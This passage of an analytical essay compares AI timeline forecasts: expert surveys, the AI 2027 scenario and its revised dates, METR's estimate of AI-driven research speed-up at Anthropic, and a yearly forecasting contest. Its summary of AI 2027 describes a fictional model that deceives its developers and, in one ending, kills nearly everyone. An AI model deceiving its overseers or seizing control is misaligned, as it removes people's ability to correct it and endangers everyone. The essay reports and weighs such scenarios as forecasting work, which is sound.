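Other surveys suggest that the result is somewhat high but not extraordinary. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 0.38 percent. The tournament question covered a narrower outcome and had a deadline, so its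 figures should be lower, but that doesn't explain the large gap between superforecasters and AI experts, who answered the same question.

Another objection, published in *Scientific American*, is that the survey's funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts AI risk among its priorities. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 paying respondents, mainly to reduce bias, and then bias the survey for a funder's sake.

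Her first point is less reassuring than she intends, because the money may be easy to find only because some funders care about this risk. The survey's openness is a better safeguard. The team preregistered its analysis plan and published the questions and anonymized answers, and Adamczewski rebuilt the whole analysis with new code. This makes the numbers hard to distort, but a group's interests still influence which questions it asks.

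### The forecasts compared with events

Grace and her co-authors acknowledge that AI researchers are not trained forecasters, but the survey's milestones have predicted dates, so the researchers' accuracy can be checked.

Levermore (2023) scored the specific tasks from the 2016 round. In his judgment, the researchers had expected nine of them to happen by early 2023, and ten had. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), was 0.21. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Levermore considered 0.21 fairly good, and the score got worse when he moved all the forecasts later or earlier by a factor of 1.5. The researchers were about right on the overall pace but only slightly better than chance at predicting which tasks would come first.

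The 2023 round's forecasts were much less accurate for mathematics. One milestone was solving a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Grace and colleagues reported a 50 percent chance of this by about 2050, 27 years away. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved with the use of AI in November 2026, 24 years before that date. AI has also solved other famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Even if people guided some of this work more than the milestone allows, the forecast was far too slow.

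Respondents expected AI to reach another mathematical milestone, routinely choosing and proving theorems good enough for top journals, in about 2045. It is harder to say whether AI has reached this one, but 2045 no longer looks plausible. Respondents had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it reached either mathematical milestone.

A 50 percent date of 2050 still allows some chance of an earlier success. The averaged HLMI forecast had a similar midpoint, with a 10 percent chance by 2027. If opinions about unsolved problems were spread in much the same way, the researchers gave roughly a one-in-ten chance to what then happened. One such surprise would be unremarkable, but the forecasts for AI research also look late, since AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. The 50 percent dates were about 2035 for replicating a machine learning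 paper and about 2042 for carrying out and writing up a new study.

The coding forecasts were closer. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment website from scratch and to download and fine-tune (further train) a language model. AI agents can now do both, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Respondents also gave at least even odds that within ten years AI would be able to find and fix a security flaw in widely used open-source software. The British tests of OpenAI's models have shown that AI can do the attacker's half of that task, finding its way through a network with no planted weaknesses.

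HLMI will not necessarily arrive decades early as well, because it requires machines to do every task, including physical ones. Respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house, for example, in about 2040, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about robots. But the forecasting errors do make 2047 a poor guide to when AI might match people at purely intellectual work.

Newer surveys have not given much earlier dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave forecasts for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, the same year as the 2023 forecast for HLMI. HLMI should take longer, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute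 also asked its panel to assume that the milestone would arrive this century, which tends to make the dates earlier. Its experts still gave a slightly later date than the researchers surveyed in 2023, despite an easier target in those respects and more than two further years of progress.

The panel expected much faster progress on software. Its median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and its median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028. Both groups expected AI to reach that success rate on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened in April.

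## The AI Futures Project's scenarios and forecasts

The AI Futures Project expects AI to advance much faster than most people in those surveys do. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, 2025), a scenario forecast published on April 3, 2025. *AI 2027* describes a path from unreliable AI assistants, in under three years, to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to turn the team's material into a readable story.

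### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* follows, month by month, a fictional American company called OpenBrain that concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. Each model does more of the work of producing the next, so the time between models shrinks. By early 2027 the company has AI that programs better than any person, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence.

A commenter on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, explained the reasoning behind this. Once AI can do all the programming, people might need about five more years to build AI that can do all AI research if they worked without AI's help. They would have that help, though, and if it made research five times as fast, the work would take one year, or less if the speed-up kept growing.

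In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model has been deceiving them, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using the model because it fears losing to China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and builds models whose reasoning people can follow, and humans keep control, although a handful of people hold most of it.

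The story moves faster than its authors' median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year, and his co-authors' medians were later. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland defended the amount of detail, saying that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each is improbable.

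### Reception

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read the scenario. That is better evidence of an official audience than Palisade has offered, but it does not show that he acted on the forecast.

Kevin Roose, the same newspaper's technology columnist, covered the launch in a piece that The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He quoted Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the forecast lacked a scientific basis. Some researchers were more receptive. The Interconnects commenter, replying to a skeptical article there, called the scenario "quite aggressive, but plausible". The team also published a roundup of objections and its replies to them, which Alexander listed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA*.

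Kokotajlo's forecasting record helped the project get attention. On the scenario's website, he and his colleagues say his earlier scenario, from 2021, anticipated export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs, though they concede it got many things wrong.

### How the authors calculated the date

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, working with the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimated when AI would program better than the best human engineers. Their main input was METR's measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had found that horizons were doubling about every seven months. The forecasters chose a horizon that a superhuman programmer would need, extended the trend to that point, and allowed for AI speeding up research. They ran the calculation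 many times with different inputs to get a range of dates. In a separate method, they estimated when AI would reach top scores on a set of machine learning tasks and added time for the skills those tasks left out.

The date depends most on whether the doublings get faster. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks and needs to do tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours. That requires a little over seven doublings, which take 52 months at seven months each. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they take 38 months.

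The accelerating curve also has the odd property that the horizon becomes infinite within a fixed time, however short it is at the start, because the doubling times add up to a fixed total, 70 months in this example. If AI could do only one-second tasks today, it would reach month-long tasks less than two years later than it would from its actual starting point on the accelerating curve, but almost seven years later on the ordinary one.

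In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal focused on the accelerating curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, arguing that it had little evidence behind it, fit past data poorly, and produced an early date almost regardless of what AI could do at the time. Lifland accepted some specific errors and revised the model, but he defended the idea of acceleration on the grounds that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

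The argument for acceleration is reasonable, but it does not establish how strong the acceleration should be, and the date depends on that. The authors have since moved toward the critic's position. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". The authors do not know which horizon would amount to full automation of programming, or whether any finite one would, and disagreements about acceleration can produce vastly different dates.

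### Later dates, then earlier ones

The team replaced its model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The team also renamed the milestone "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

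Kokotajlo's median soon began moving back, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the later updates show.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Start of rapid self-improvement | 2028 | later |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | not given here |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | Lifland's moved by a similar amount |
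| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The medians hide a lot of doubt. In August, Lifland's 90 percent date for the Automated Coder was 2070, while Kokotajlo's was 2030.

By then the authors preferred a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They assumed that the amount of uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, the doubling time was five months and the uplift needed was 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall estimate was six months earlier.

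Today's uplift is the uncertain number. A METR experiment found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Raising the starting uplift from 1.2 to 4, with the rest of Kokotajlo's inputs unchanged, moves the date from 2029 to 2027.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared the scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and reported that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent, and in August to between 70 and 90 percent. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected benchmarks and data center construction, while uplift, which matters most to the scenario, had reached only 17 percent of its predicted level. Someone replying for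 Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. This was a fair point about commercial demand, but it did not explain the low uplift figure.

### METR's assessment and the November update

On November 5, 2026, a small METR team reported new evidence on uplift after spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

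The main public measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

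METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The report also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

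Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both computing power and better software. If each used to supply half, and computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Improving software requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor. Allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that the required increase is roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

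Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's numbers to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or about 2^0.8. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. By this estimate, the speedup was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though uplift had been the scenario's least accurate prediction only nine months earlier.

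All the authors now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

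| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the software speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
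| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The February date is the weakest. It comes from keeping the rare runs in which a model that had just failed badly happened to be right, and it moves later if those runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The authors say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

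A lower reading of METR's data would be much less surprising. If progress is 1.4 times as fast overall and AI causes 80 percent of the speedup, AI alone makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models make the higher reading more convincing. Even so, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

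The update also advocates an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, for which it refers readers to the project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*. The case for preparing for 2027 is strong even at Mowshowitz's odds, but the public evidence does not support much confidence in that particular year.

### Scoring forecasts one year at a time

The AI Futures Project has also helped test short-term forecasts. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication that Lifland co-founded, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analyzed the 421 entries with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most entrants had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, compared with 2047 in the 2023 ESPAI, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that HLMI would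 turn out extremely badly.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
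| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | low | 60% chance | yes |
| OpenAI raises its biological, chemical and nuclear risk level to high | medium | 30% chance | yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | low | 65% chance | yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | medium | 40% chance | void, category dropped |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
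| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The second figures for software and mathematics include OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open. The combined forecast was about right on most benchmarks but far too low on hacking and revenue. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic entrants expected would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

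Vollmer placed 10th, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st among 413 ranked entrants, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Lifland kept his entry anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. All three of his colleagues did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress.

These results are good, but they are only weak evidence about the longer forecasts. The AI Futures Project suggests that a naive reading of the accuracy on benchmarks puts the world on track for HLMI in 2030. Yet people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmark scores just as well. Someone can correctly predict next year's scores and still be wrong about how soon high scores will lead to machines that replace researchers.

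Entries for the 2026 round closed on January 25. The round again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds uplift, the quantity behind the November revision. Final scoring cannot be done until the year ends.
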